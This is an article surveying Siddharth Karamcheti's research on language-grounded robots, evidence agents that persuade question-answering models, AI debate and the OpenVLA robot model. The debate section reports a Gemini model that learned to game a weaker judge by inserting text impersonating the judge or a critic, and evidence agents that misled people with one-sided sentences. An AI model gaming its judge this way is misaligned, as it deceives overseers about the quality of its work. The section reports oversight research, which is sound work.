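# Siddharth Karamcheti: a research career from Brown and Facebook AI Research to Stanford and Georgia Tech

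## Career in outline and undergraduate research at Brown

Siddharth Karamcheti is a roboticist who studies how robots can learn from people and follow instructions in ordinary language. He is an assistant professor in the School of Interactive Computing at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which announced his arrival in August 2026 in *Incoming Professor Envisions World of Humans and Robots Working Together*. His faculty page there, *Siddharth Karamcheti*, lists a bachelor's degree in computer science and literary arts from Brown University (2018) and a doctorate in computer science from Stanford University (2025).

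At Brown, his advisers were Eugene Charniak, a specialist in natural language processing, and the roboticist Stefanie Tellex. He then spent a year, from about mid-2018 to mid-2019, as a resident at Facebook AI Research in New York, where his work included programs that learn to convince a question-answering model. In May 2019, the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy described him in *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2019) as finishing the residency and about to start at Stanford.

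Karamcheti was a doctoral student at Stanford from 2019 to 2025, co-advised by Percy Liang, according to the *People* page of ILIAD, Dorsa Sadigh's robotics lab. During those years he also worked on large models for language, images and robots at the AI company Hugging Face and, as an intern, at the Toyota Research Institute. In a February 2025 University of Washington lecture, *Language-Driven Learning for Interactive Robotics*, he described two aims of his doctoral work: giving robots basic competence and letting them keep improving through human feedback. According to the Stanford lab, he next became a research scientist at the Toyota Research Institute. Georgia Tech lists a later position as Autonomy Research Lead at the company Walden Robotics.

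Open Philanthropy awarded him its AI Fellowship, which pays for doctoral study, as one of eight fellows in the 2019 class. Georgia Tech dates the award to 2018, as did the University of Washington, but *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) does not list him among that year's seven fellows. The foundation set aside about $2.3 million over five years for the 2019 class. It chose the fellows from more than 175 applicants for their academic and technical ability, careful reasoning and interest in the long-term, large-scale effects of AI. The program was part of the foundation's work on potential risks from advanced AI, but fellows had broad freedom to decide which research was most valuable.

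The conference Robotics: Science and Systems (RSS) named him an RSS Pioneer in 2024. Georgia Tech also credits him with paper awards at RSS, the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL), the robotics conference ICRA and the language-processing conference ACL, but does not distinguish wins from finalist places. His own website, *Siddharth Karamcheti*, lists three wins: best paper at a 2017 workshop on language grounding for robots, an outstanding paper award at ACL in 2021, and best paper at ICRA in 2024 for work by a large collaboration. It lists him as a finalist at an RSS workshop in 2022, RSS in 2023 and CoRL in 2024. The RSS organizers also list the 2023 paper, Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues' *Language-Driven Representation Learning for Robotics*, as a nominee.

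### Grounding, rewards, policies and demonstrations

Language grounding means linking words to things, goals or actions in the world that a robot can act on. A robot has grounded "the blue room" once it has linked the phrase to a particular room it can drive to. Karamcheti's undergraduate thesis, *Grounding Natural Language to Goals for Abstraction, Generalization, and Interpretability* (2018), used the term more broadly to include turning language into database queries.

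A reward function is a formal statement of a task's goal, which a planner or learner is designed to satisfy. In the Brown work it is usually a simple test, such as whether the chair is in the blue room. A policy is the rule or trained network that turns what a robot observes into its next action. A demonstration is a recording of a person doing a task with the robot, used as training data.

In the Brown systems, a planner computed the policy from the reward function, so the systems needed no demonstrations. The planner solved a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts: the possible states of the world, the robot's possible actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, the reward, and a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

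### Commands at different levels of detail

Karamcheti and his fellow student Dilip Arumugam contributed equally to the earliest paper on Karamcheti's list, *Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities* (Arumugam, Karamcheti et al., 2017). The paper starts with a forklift lesson in which the instructor says "Grab a pallet," "Make sure your forks are centered" and "Tilt back a little bit" within thirty seconds. A trainee easily follows instructions that vary in detail like this, but the robot systems of the time assumed that all commands came at one fixed level of detail.

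Many of those systems also translated a command directly into a sequence of actions, which fails when the world changes partway through. In 2015 MacGlashan and colleagues avoided that problem by translating the command into a reward function and leaving the actions to a planner. The planner can plan again if something goes wrong, and the same language model works for a robot with different actions. But their reward functions were all at one level of abstraction too. A single MDP can in principle include both coarse and fine goals, but this makes planning very slow.

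The 2017 system therefore infers the level of detail along with the goal. Given a command $c$, it picks the level $l$ and the goal $m$ that are jointly most probable:

$$\hat{l}, \hat{m} = \arg\max_{l,m} \Pr(l, m \mid c)$$

It then hands $m$ to a hierarchical planner, which starts at level $l$. The robot operates in Cleanup World, a small simulated floor plan of colored rooms with open doors and objects that the robot can push. Cleanup World has three levels. At the bottom level, the robot moves one step north, south, east or west. The middle level consists only of rooms and doors, and the top level only of rooms.

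"Bring the chair to the blue room" belongs at the top level because it describes an end state and leaves the route open. Its goal is `blockInRegion block0 roomIsBlue`, a condition that holds once the chair (`block0`) is in the blue room. The planner first chooses moves between rooms, then breaks each one into moves through doors, and then breaks those into single steps. "Turn and move one spot to the right" belongs at the bottom level. Its goal is `goWest` because the simulated robot faces south, so west is on its right. This command needs almost no planning, and searching for a route across the whole building would waste effort.

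The goal refers to "the room that is blue" rather than room 1 so that it stays correct when the map changes. If the blue room were room 1 in every training example, a model that learned to output `room1` would appear to work until someone swapped the blue and green rooms. It would then send every chair meant for the blue room to the green one. Arumugam and Karamcheti's model outputs only the description, and a separate lookup table finds the room that fits it on the current map. This works because each color occurs once, and a building with two blue rooms would need a more sophisticated method.

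### How well it worked

Arumugam and colleagues collected training data through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where workers watched videos of ten tasks and wrote the command they would give a robot, at a level of detail set in advance. After removing fewer than 30 nonsensical entries, the researchers had 3,047 commands: 1,309 at the bottom level, 872 in the middle and 866 at the top. They used these to compare four language models, all tiny by present standards, which scored the possible goals for a given command.

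| Model | How it treats the command | Correct level | Correct goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Model 2 | Statistical translation, with the goal as the "foreign" sentence | 79.87% | 27.26% |
| Multi-NN | Neural network that ignores word order; separate outputs for each level | 93.51% | 36.05% |
| Multi-RNN | Recurrent network that reads the words in order; separate outputs for each level | 95.71% | 80.11% |
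| Single-RNN | The same kind of reader, with one output covering every pair of level and goal | 95.91% | 80.46% |

The largest gain, from 36% to 80%, comes with taking word order into account. This is plausible because "take the chair from the red room to the green room" and the reverse command contain the same words. The researchers attributed Single-RNN's lead over Multi-RNN to sharing what it learns across levels, but a lead of a third of a percentage point is weak evidence for that. The comparison with the translation model also somewhat favors the new networks. MacGlashan and colleagues had reported better results with the translation model when they added a model of which tasks are likely, which the 2017 experiment left out.

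To test more directly whether the level matters, the researchers trained Single-RNN on commands from one level and tested it on another. A model trained on top-level commands got 87.91% of new top-level commands right but only 14.19% of bottom-level ones. A model trained on bottom-level commands got 77.67% right at that level and 23.26% at the top. Training on middle-level commands still gave 74.65% on top-level ones, so most of the difficulty is in transferring between step-by-step directions and the two higher levels.

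The paper claims that the robot responds within a second on 90% of tasks, while a planner without a hierarchy takes more than twenty seconds on half of them. These figures are for an enlarged Cleanup World with $2^{18}$ states and cover only commands that the language model had interpreted correctly. In the original world, with $2^{14}$ states, the gain was much smaller. The hierarchical planner was at least twice as fast in over half the cases but slower in 23% of them, because setting up the hierarchy takes time. In the larger world it was slower in only 10% of cases, and then by less than 4%.

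The hierarchy was only partly responsible for the fast planner's speed. The planner also used a rule of thumb about distance to guide its search at the lowest level, and without that rule it lost much of its advantage in the larger world. The rule is little use for a task like "fetch the chair, then go back" until the hierarchy has divided the task into simple trips.

The team also ran the system on a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, in a scaled-down copy of the world. An expert user spoke commands ranging from "Go north" to "Take the block to the green room," and the robot started moving with no noticeable delay after the speech was transcribed. This demonstrated the complete system, but the team reported no success rate.

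Some of the errors came mostly from how workers worded the commands. Because the robot on screen faced south, some workers called that direction "north," and the model read 31.25% of the north commands as south. Others listed the steps for pushing the chair without mentioning the chair, which made the command almost identical to one for walking to the green room.

The last kind of mistake points to an oddity in the task, which sometimes requires the model to guess a destination from a route. For example, the correct goal for the command "Go three down, four over, two up" is for the robot to be in the green room. The model can learn this because every video began from the same layout. From any other starting point, the same directions would lead somewhere else, but the system would still send the robot to the green room.

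Other limits were deliberate. The researchers built the hierarchy by hand and gave the robot a fixed list of possible goals. They also assumed that each command stays at one level throughout, though the forklift instructor might switch levels partway through. They hoped later to learn the hierarchy from the way people talk instead.

### Actions and goals

Karamcheti was first author of the follow-up, *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs* (2017), written with Williams and others to address the problem of routes. The paper separates commands that name a goal ("go to the kitchen") from commands that name actions ("take three steps to the left"). Reward functions suit goal commands but are impractical for action commands, because each sequence of actions, such as "up three, down two", would need its own reward function.

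The new system, the Deep Recurrent Action/Goal Grounding Network (DRAGGN), translates every command into a function and an argument. "Go up three spaces" becomes `goUp` with the argument 3, which the robot carries out directly. "Go to the red room" becomes `agentInRoom` with the argument `roomIsRed`, which goes to a planner as before. DRAGGN has only six functions, four for directions and two for goals.

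Splitting the output also addresses a weakness of Single-RNN, which has one output for each complete pair of function and argument and so can't produce a pair missing from its training data. A system that predicts the two separately may be able to interpret "up five" after training on only "up three" and "down five." The team built two versions. Joint DRAGGN processes the command once and uses the result for both predictions, while Independent DRAGGN uses a completely separate network for each.

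| Model | Action commands | Goal commands | Unseen action combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-RNN | 95.8% | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| Joint DRAGGN | 96.6% | 87.9% | 20.2% |
| Independent DRAGGN | 97.0% | 84.9% | 97.0% |

The two versions perform similarly on familiar commands. On new combinations, the independent version is as accurate as on old ones, while the joint version averages 20% over three training runs, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. The joint version's shared reading probably lets the network memorize which numbers went with which directions. The independent version is perhaps three points less accurate on goal commands, and it suits this world particularly well because "three" means the same thing whichever way the robot is going. A person also had to split longer instructions into single commands beforehand, and the work did not cover commands that mixed a goal with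 actions.

The two papers became the first two research chapters of Karamcheti's thesis. The third moved from robots to answering questions about short stories. Karamcheti objected that users cannot see how neural networks reach an answer, so he instead treated each sentence of a story as an instruction to update a database that people can read, and answered questions by querying that database. He reported better results than existing methods, with much less training data.

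The robot work also appeared as a single article in *Autonomous Robots* in February 2019, again with Arumugam and Karamcheti as equal first authors. The 2017 preprint by Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues, *Grounding Natural Language Instructions to Semantic Goal Representations for Abstraction and Generalization*, sets three requirements for a grounding system. The system must choose the right behavior, the robot must carry it out efficiently, and both must hold for commands and surroundings that were not in the training data.

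### The question in 2026

Robot learning has since moved largely to vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and an instruction and output robot actions, with no explicit goal or level in between. The usual benchmarks give each task one fixed wording, so it is hard to tell how VLAs respond to more or less detailed instructions. *Mini-BEHAVIOR-Gran* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites both the 2017 paper and the journal article for the idea of instruction granularity. To vary granularity, the benchmark gives each of its 20 simulated household tasks instructions that range from a bare goal to step-by-step guidance.

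They first chose a measure of detail, "width", which is the largest number of facts an agent must track at once to carry out an instruction. Cleaning two shoes has a width of four, because at one point the agent must hold the rag, keep it wet, remember that the first shoe is done and find the second. They argue against using a command's place in a hierarchy because some tasks break down into many more layers than others. They aim this objection at more recent work, but it also applies to the $l$ in the 2017 formula, which has meaning only in Cleanup World. Of four candidate measures, only width correlated with lower success at every task length, though the correlation was modest (−0.26 for the shortest tasks). Counts of words, objects and verbs gave inconsistent results.

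When Huang and colleagues sorted the training instructions by width, performance followed a U shape. Agents did well with very detailed or very coarse instructions and worse with those in between. The researchers link the recovery at the coarse end to what they call shallow grounding, in which the agent learns to act mainly on what it sees and pays little attention to the words. For example, in a kitchen with dirty shoes and a rag, there may be only one sensible thing to do. The Brown model could not have taken this shortcut because its only input was the command.

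## Facebook AI Research: agents trained to convince a question-answering model

As a resident at Facebook AI Research, Karamcheti switched from working on robots to working on text. The residency paired newcomers with Facebook researchers to work on problems that interested both, according to Meta Research's *Q&A with Facebook AI residents Tatiana Likhomanenko and Siddharth Karamcheti* (2019).

He continued working on language grounding through LIGHT, a text-only fantasy adventure game. In *Learning to Speak and Act in a Fantasy Text Adventure Game*, Urbanek, Fan and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers write the game's 663 locations, 1,755 characters and 3,462 objects, then collected 10,777 conversations between pairs of people playing characters who could also act and show emotion. The best model picked the real next line out of 20 candidates 76.5% of the time, compared with 87.5% for people.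 In *Generating Interactive Worlds with Text*, Fan, Urbanek and colleagues (2019) trained models to arrange the locations, characters and objects into new worlds. Karamcheti was third of ten authors on the first paper and sixth of eleven on the second, which suggests a supporting role.

Karamcheti was second of six authors on a project led by Ethan Perez, then at New York University. In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) built programs that find the sentences in a passage that best support a given answer to a question. They did not state how they divided the work, though Perez's account hosts the code. The paper came out in September 2019, and they presented it that November at a language-processing conference in Hong Kong.

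### How an agent picks its evidence

The system starts with a judge model, a question-answering model that takes a passage and gives each possible answer a probability. Each answer, right or wrong, has its own evidence agent, a program that picks sentences from the passage to support it. The judge is given only those sentences, and the agent tries to make the judge's probability for its answer as high as possible.

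The best judges were two sizes of BERT, a language model from 2018. The larger one answered 69.4% of questions correctly on one of the exams, compared with an estimated ceiling of 94.5% for people. Current models are far stronger, so the paper is now interesting mainly for its method and its tests on people.

Trying every possible set of sentences would take too long, so an agent adds one sentence at a time. At step $t$, the agent for answer $i$ picks the sentence numbered

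$$e_{i,t} = \arg\max_{e'} \; p_\phi(i \mid \{S(e')\} \cup E(i,t-1), Q, A)$$

Here $S(e')$ is a candidate sentence, $E(i,t-1)$ is the evidence the agent has already chosen, $Q$ is the question, $A$ is the list of answers and $p_\phi$ is the judge's probability. The agent tries adding each sentence to its evidence and keeps the one that gives answer $i$ the highest probability under the judge.

In an invented example, a passage explains why Mara missed her train. The two possible answers are that she overslept and that the road was blocked, and the second is correct. The table shows the probability, also invented, that the judge assigns to the answer that she overslept.

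| Sentence | Shown alone | Shown with sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mara's alarm rang at six. | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 2. She slept for another ten minutes. | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3. On the way, a fallen tree blocked the road for an hour. | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 4. She reached the station just after the train left. | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The agent for "she overslept" first picks sentence 2, which scores highest alone. It then tries each other sentence with sentence 2 and adds sentence 4, which raises the probability of its answer to 0.80. The judge now gives the wrong answer the highest probability, but it was not given the sentence about the tree.

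This greedy rule never reconsiders a choice, so it can miss two sentences that are persuasive only together. But it takes only 54 trials to pick three sentences from a passage of 18, while testing every possible trio would take 816.

Agents can also compete. In a free-for-all, they add sentences to one pool, and each considers the whole pool when choosing its next sentence. The rival agent in the example would add the sentence about the tree, and the probability that Mara overslept would fall to 0.30. In a round robin, agents compete in pairs, and an answer's final probability is its average over those contests.

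Perez and Karamcheti's team compared two kinds of agent. A search agent queries the judge on every sentence, as in the example. A learned agent is a neural network trained to predict the judge's reaction, so it doesn't consult the judge when it picks evidence. Its training needs no answer key because it learns to predict what the judge believes. The team trained one version to predict the sentence that search would choose, another to predict the judge's resulting probability, and a third to predict the change in that probability.

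### What the evidence did to people

Evidence that convinces a neural network may not convince a person, so the researchers also had people act as the judge. They used 100 questions each from RACE and DREAM, two collections of English exams for Chinese students. RACE has written passages and four answers per question, while DREAM has dialogues and three answers. Teachers had written plausible wrong answers, so every agent could find some support for its answer.

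Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the question, the answers and one sentence from the passage. Five people responded for each pairing of a question with a supported answer. These are the RACE results:

| Sentence shown | Chose the supported answer, overall | When it was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0% | 52.5% | 15.8% |
| Picked by a person | 41.6% | 75.1% | 30.4% |
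| Picked by a search agent (smaller BERT) | 38.4% | 68.4% | 28.4% |
| Picked by a learned agent (predicting probability) | 42.0% | 74.6% | 31.1% |

The learned agent was as persuasive as the human pickers, but much of its success came from misleading people. When it supported a wrong answer, people chose that answer nearly twice as often. Three of every four supported answers were wrong, so these choices account for about two thirds of the overall rise, from 25% to 42%, in how often people chose the supported answer.

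Perez and colleagues emphasized that agents supported right answers more easily than wrong ones. On RACE, though, that mostly reflects where people started, because they could guess the right answer about half the time from the question and options alone. The learned agent's sentence multiplied the odds of choosing a right answer by about 2.7 and a wrong one by about 2.4, so it was nearly as persuasive for wrong answers as for right ones.

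On DREAM, right answers had a clearer advantage. The same kind of agent raised the rate at which they were chosen from 43.3% to 77.3%, but raised the rate for wrong answers only from 28.4% to 36.3%. Sentences picked by people followed the same pattern on both exams, so the danger comes from one-sided evidence, whether a person or an agent selects it.

The learned agent beat the search agent on RACE, even though search directly maximizes what the learned agent only estimates. The researchers attribute this to search also finding sentences that exploit quirks of the judge. In one example, the judge had to identify a former name of Yueyang Tower in China. Search agents convinced it of "Xianmei Tower" and "Sanzui Tower". The passage mentions pavilions with those names, but the sentences the agents chose were not evidence for either answer. A learned agent has trouble predicting such flukes, so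 it tends to choose sentences that work for more general reasons.

Further analysis supported this explanation. Learned agents predicted the search agent's choice most accurately when a sentence had a large effect on the judge, and people tended to find the same sentences convincing. Evidence from learned agents also worked best on other judge models, which chose the supported answer more than 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. But the 3.6-point gap between learned and search agents is small for a test of 100 questions. It disappeared on DREAM, perhaps because DREAM has about a fourteenth as much training data.

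Later language models also responded to evidence differently from people. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 contentious questions, like whether aspartame is linked to cancer, along with two web excerpts that supported opposite answers. Scientific references, which help convince people, made little difference or even made an excerpt less convincing to the models. Adding an opening line stating that the text was about the question made the models substantially more likely to give that excerpt's answer.

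### Reading a fifth of the passage

People did much better when they saw evidence for every answer at once. On RACE, they answered 73.2% of questions correctly after reading an average of 3.3 sentences, compared with 82.3% after reading the whole passage, which averaged 18.2 sentences, and 52.5% after reading none of it. On DREAM, they scored 83.8% with 2.4 sentences and 93.0% with the full 12.2.

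The best RACE result came from simple search agents that matched sentences to answers by their wording, but competition between the agents was only partly responsible for it. Choosing sentences for their similarity to the question, without favoring any answer, already gave 69.7%.

A more accurate judge model did not guarantee better evidence. On DREAM, people scored 83.8% with evidence from search agents that used the smaller BERT as their judge, but only 75.0% when the agents used the larger BERT. The larger model answered questions more accurately, but its agents found stronger evidence for wrong answers and weaker evidence for right ones.

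Sentences selected by the agents also helped judge models answer questions about passages longer than those they were trained on. The researchers trained a judge on RACE passages of at most 12 sentences, then tested it on passages averaging 30. It scored 44.1% with the full text and 50.2% with sentences selected by competing agents. Random sentences gave 44.7%, so the gain didn't come simply from shortening the text. A judge trained on all of RACE still did better, scoring 60.0%.

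The same short-passage judge improved from 65.0% to 68.9% on long DREAM dialogues. A judge trained on middle-school questions improved from 50.7% to 53.0% on high-school questions, gaining most on the kinds of question it had handled worst. It became less accurate on easy questions that it could answer by matching words.

### AI debate

Perez and colleagues noted that extracting evidence could be seen as "a form of debate". Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In their proposal, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or weaker model decides between them. This rests on the idea that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. The 2019 agents could only quote the passage, so they could leave out the truth but not invent facts.

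In 2022, short written debates failed to help people answer hard reading questions, including in a study Perez co-wrote. Debate did better in 2023 and 2024 when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, much as the 2019 agents could. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that when debaters lacked such an advantage, debate did not reliably beat asking the judge directly.

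More recent experiments compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer. The single-adviser setup resembles the 2019 test with one sentence. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half had mainstream views of the disease and half were skeptics. GPT-4o supplied the arguments in 448 debates and 448 sessions with one adviser.

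Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with one adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. As in 2019, a single adviser could persuade people of both right and wrong answers. A correct adviser persuaded 75% of the judges who had started out wrong, and a mistaken one persuaded 51% of those who had started out right. Debate's advantage over a single adviser was 15.2 points among people with mainstream views. Among skeptics it was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

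Carro and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, argue about little-known scientific and technological developments before 507 people in five set-ups. About half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. The debate group had more room to improve because it started lower, but it also finished almost nine points higher. Weighting votes by each person's confidence raised accuracy to 65.3%, while group discussion after the debate did not improve it.

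Results with AI judges are less consistent. In the 2025 study, AI judges given the backgrounds and beliefs of particular people were 78.5% accurate after debate, better than the human judges. In Carro and colleagues' tests without assigned beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance, and that of the small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

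*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In its experiments, one model solved programming or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge marked it right or wrong. In three of five pairings of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with the critic than when it heard only the solver's defense. In the other two, the critic made no difference. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

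Those experiments didn't train models to win, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind did in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They rewarded a Gemini model when its solutions to math problems convinced a weaker Gemini judge. When the model trained without an opponent, it soon learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and more than halfway through training, almost all its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. The 2019 search agents did a less serious version of this when they found sentences that convinced only their own judge.

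Adding a critic, whose reward rose the more often the judge rejected a solution, kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer and raised the model's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Another round of argument helped here when the researchers weakened the judge, although it made no measurable difference in Elasky and colleagues' tests.

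But the critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs it won almost every contest by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. They think players will probably exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They tested only math problems with answers they could check, so it is not yet known whether debate training works as well on questions without a checkable answer.

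## Stanford and Toyota Research Institute: large models for language and robots

At Stanford, Karamcheti worked with the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which his co-adviser Percy Liang directed. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The center's report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), had more than 100 authors. It warned that every adapted model inherits the defects of its foundation model.

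Karamcheti led the robotics section, which he wrote with eight others. They identified data as the main obstacle. Language and vision models could learn from text and images already online, but someone had to collect robot data on physical machines. They suggested drawing on more general sources, such as videos of people. They also expected foundation models to make robots easier to instruct and teach, which would make reliability and safety, including formal safety evaluation, more important.

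### Training the same model five times

Also in August 2021, Karamcheti and Laurel Orr released Mistral, a codebase for training language models reproducibly, as equal first authors. It is unrelated to the French AI company of the same name. Stanford CRFM (2021) explained that companies had published impressive models without the code, data or details needed to repeat the training.

The team retrained GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, in versions with 124 million and 355 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). It followed standard practice, but runs kept crashing at different points, and the problem was worse with larger models.

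The team used detailed logs to trace the crashes to attention, the step in which the network weighs each word against others. To save time and memory, the code stored most numbers in 16 bits, a format that cannot hold values above 65,504, and some attention values grew past that limit. Changing the learning rate and other settings did not help. Deep in other groups' code, the team eventually found a fix, which was to do that one calculation in 32 bits. NVIDIA's code also divided some of the values by the layer's number, which kept them small in deep networks. Mistral adopted both fixes.

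The team then trained five copies of each size, each with a different random seed, which determines the random choices in training. All ten runs finished, but many showed signs of a possible flaw. The training software multiplies very small numbers by a scaling factor so that they don't round to zero, and it lowers the factor after an overflow. The factor was noticeably lower in some runs than in others. The team did not know whether this made the models less useful, or whether other groups' models had the same problem. It saved 610 snapshots of each model for researchers to study and published the logs, including those of the failed runs.

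### From captioned video to Prismatic

Karamcheti was first author of Voltron (2023), his next large-model project, which took up the suggestion of learning from videos of people. Voltron trains a network to turn images into features, lists of numbers that a robot policy can use in place of raw pixels. The network learns from captioned videos in two ways. It fills in hidden parts of a frame with the help of the caption, which teaches it about shapes and positions, and it produces the caption from the frames, which teaches it what is happening. Across five kinds of robot-learning problem, Voltron's features did better than earlier ones, especially where the robot needed to understand more than shapes and positions.

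Prismatic (2024), again with Karamcheti as first author, moved from features to complete vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and produce text. The project compared design choices such as how to process images, which visual encoder and language model to use, and how to train them together. In the resulting model, a visual encoder turns image patches into features, a small network called a projector converts them into a form the language model accepts, and the language model, Llama 2, produces the answer.

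Prismatic's encoder combines two existing encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2. SigLIP was trained on images with text and is good at recognizing what things are. DINOv2 was trained on images alone and adds information about where they are. A robot needs both kinds of information to pick up the right object.

Karamcheti next shared equal first authorship of *OpenVLA* (2024) with Moo Jin Kim and Karl Pertsch. *OpenVLA* adapted Prismatic to control robots, after testing three VLMs as the starting point. In scenes with several objects, a model built on LLaVA succeeded 35 percentage points more often than one built on IDEFICS-1, and Prismatic added roughly another 10 points.

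Two lessons from earlier work on VLMs, including Prismatic, did not hold for robots. VLMs usually do better when developers leave the visual encoder unchanged during training, but OpenVLA's encoder needed further training, probably because the original features lacked fine spatial detail. Higher-resolution images also help VLMs on many tests, but they tripled OpenVLA's training time and made no measurable difference to its performance.

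### How a movement becomes a token

OpenVLA follows the approach of RT-2, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that Google announced in July 2023. In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Lee (2026) compares RT-2's importance for robotics to GPT-3's for language models. But Google did not release RT-2, so other researchers could not study or adapt it.

A language model produces text by choosing one token, a word or piece of a word, after another from a fixed vocabulary. To control a robot in the same way, it needs tokens that stand for movements. Each OpenVLA action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. For each number, the developers took the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data and divided it into 256 equal bins, numbered 0 to 255. A value $a$ within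 that range goes into bin

$$b = \left\lfloor 256 \cdot \frac{a - q_1}{q_{99} - q_1} \right\rfloor$$

where $q_1$ and $q_{99}$ are the two percentiles and the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the range for forward and backward movement runs from −2.56 to +2.56 cm and each bin is 0.02 cm wide. A forward movement of 1.013 cm is 3.573 cm above the bottom of the range, or 178.65 bins, so it goes into bin 178. When the model outputs the token for bin 178, the robot moves 1.01 cm, the middle value of that bin. The rounding error is 0.003 cm.

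RT-2 set the range using the smallest and largest values in the data instead of percentiles. In the example, two stray movements of 20 cm, one forward and one back, would then stretch the range to 40 cm and make every bin almost eight times as wide.

Llama 2's vocabulary has only 100 spare tokens, so Kim and colleagues overwrote its 256 least-used tokens. Training then works as it does for text. The model receives a camera image and an instruction such as "put eggplant into pot", and learns to predict the seven tokens that match what the robot did in the demonstration.

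The finished model has about 7 billion parameters and learned from 970,000 demonstrations in Open X-Embodiment. Karamcheti also contributed to this collection, which pools more than 70 datasets from many labs and robots. The developers kept only data from single-arm robots with at least one outside camera, and gave more weight to datasets with varied tasks and scenes. Training took 14 days on 64 A100 processors and made 27 passes through the data, compared with the usual one or two for language models.

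OpenVLA's developers also tried adding DROID to its training data. DROID is a dataset of demonstrations that many labs recorded in everyday settings with the same type of robot arm, and Karamcheti was its research lead for data curation and annotation. OpenVLA remained poor at predicting DROID's actions, so the developers dropped the dataset for the last third of training. They suspected that such varied data needed a larger model or a larger share of the training.

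### The comparison with RT-2-X

The main comparison was with RT-2-X, a version of RT-2 with 55 billion parameters that Google trained on an earlier selection of Open X-Embodiment data. The researchers ran both models on two robots, using the same tasks and starting positions. Most tests changed something from the training data, such as the background or the shape of an object. The table groups the results by type of test. On some WidowX tasks, the researchers gave half credit for partial success.

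| Test | Trials per model | OpenVLA | RT-2-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX: new appearance, background or clutter | 50 | 87% | 52% |
| WidowX: new positions | 20 | 60% | 55% |
| WidowX: new sizes and shapes | 30 | 77% | 27% |
| WidowX: new objects or instructions | 40 | 36% | 39% |
| WidowX: choosing the object named | 30 | 90% | 85% |
| **WidowX, all tests** | 170 | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| Google robot: familiar conditions | 25 | 88% | 72% |
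| Google robot: unfamiliar conditions | 35 | 83% | 83% |
| **Google robot, all tests** | 60 | 85.0% | 78.3% |

Over all 230 trials, OpenVLA's success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher than RT-2-X's, with about an eighth of the parameters. Octo and RT-1-X, two older open models that were not built on a vision-language model, succeeded in 18% to 34% of trials on each robot.

OpenVLA's lead is narrower than the overall figure suggests. On WidowX, almost all of it came from tests with new appearances or shapes. On the Google robot, the models tied in unfamiliar conditions, and OpenVLA had four more successes in familiar ones. RT-2-X's lead with new objects and instructions is even weaker evidence, because it rests on a margin of one success in 40 trials. Kim and colleagues had expected RT-2-X to do better there because Google trained it on internet and robot data together, which helps preserve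 what the model learned from the internet.

The OpenVLA paper attributes the model's lead to its combined visual encoder, more demonstrations (970,000 against the larger model's 350,000) and cleaner data. The cleaning removed, for example, recorded actions in which the WidowX robot did not move. Model size was therefore only one of several differences, and the result does not show that a small VLA is generally as good as a large one.

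### Adapting OpenVLA, and its weaknesses

Other labs mostly need a model that they can adapt to their own robot. Kim and colleagues tested how well OpenVLA could be adapted to seven tasks with a Franka arm, using 10 to 150 new demonstrations of each. OpenVLA had the best average and was the only method to succeed at least half the time on every task. On average it beat Diffusion Policy by 20.4 points. Diffusion Policy, which generates a series of movements by gradually refining random noise, learned each task from scratch. It was as good or better on narrow tasks with one instruction, such as putting a carrot in a bowl, and its movements were smoother. OpenVLA did better when there were several objects and the instruction determined which one to move.

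Adapting the whole model took eight A100 processors, but a method called LoRA needed only one for 10 to 15 hours. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters, in this case 1.4% as many as in the full model. The model adapted with LoRA succeeded in 68.2% of trials, against 69.7% for full training, a difference too small to distinguish the two methods with only 33 trials each.

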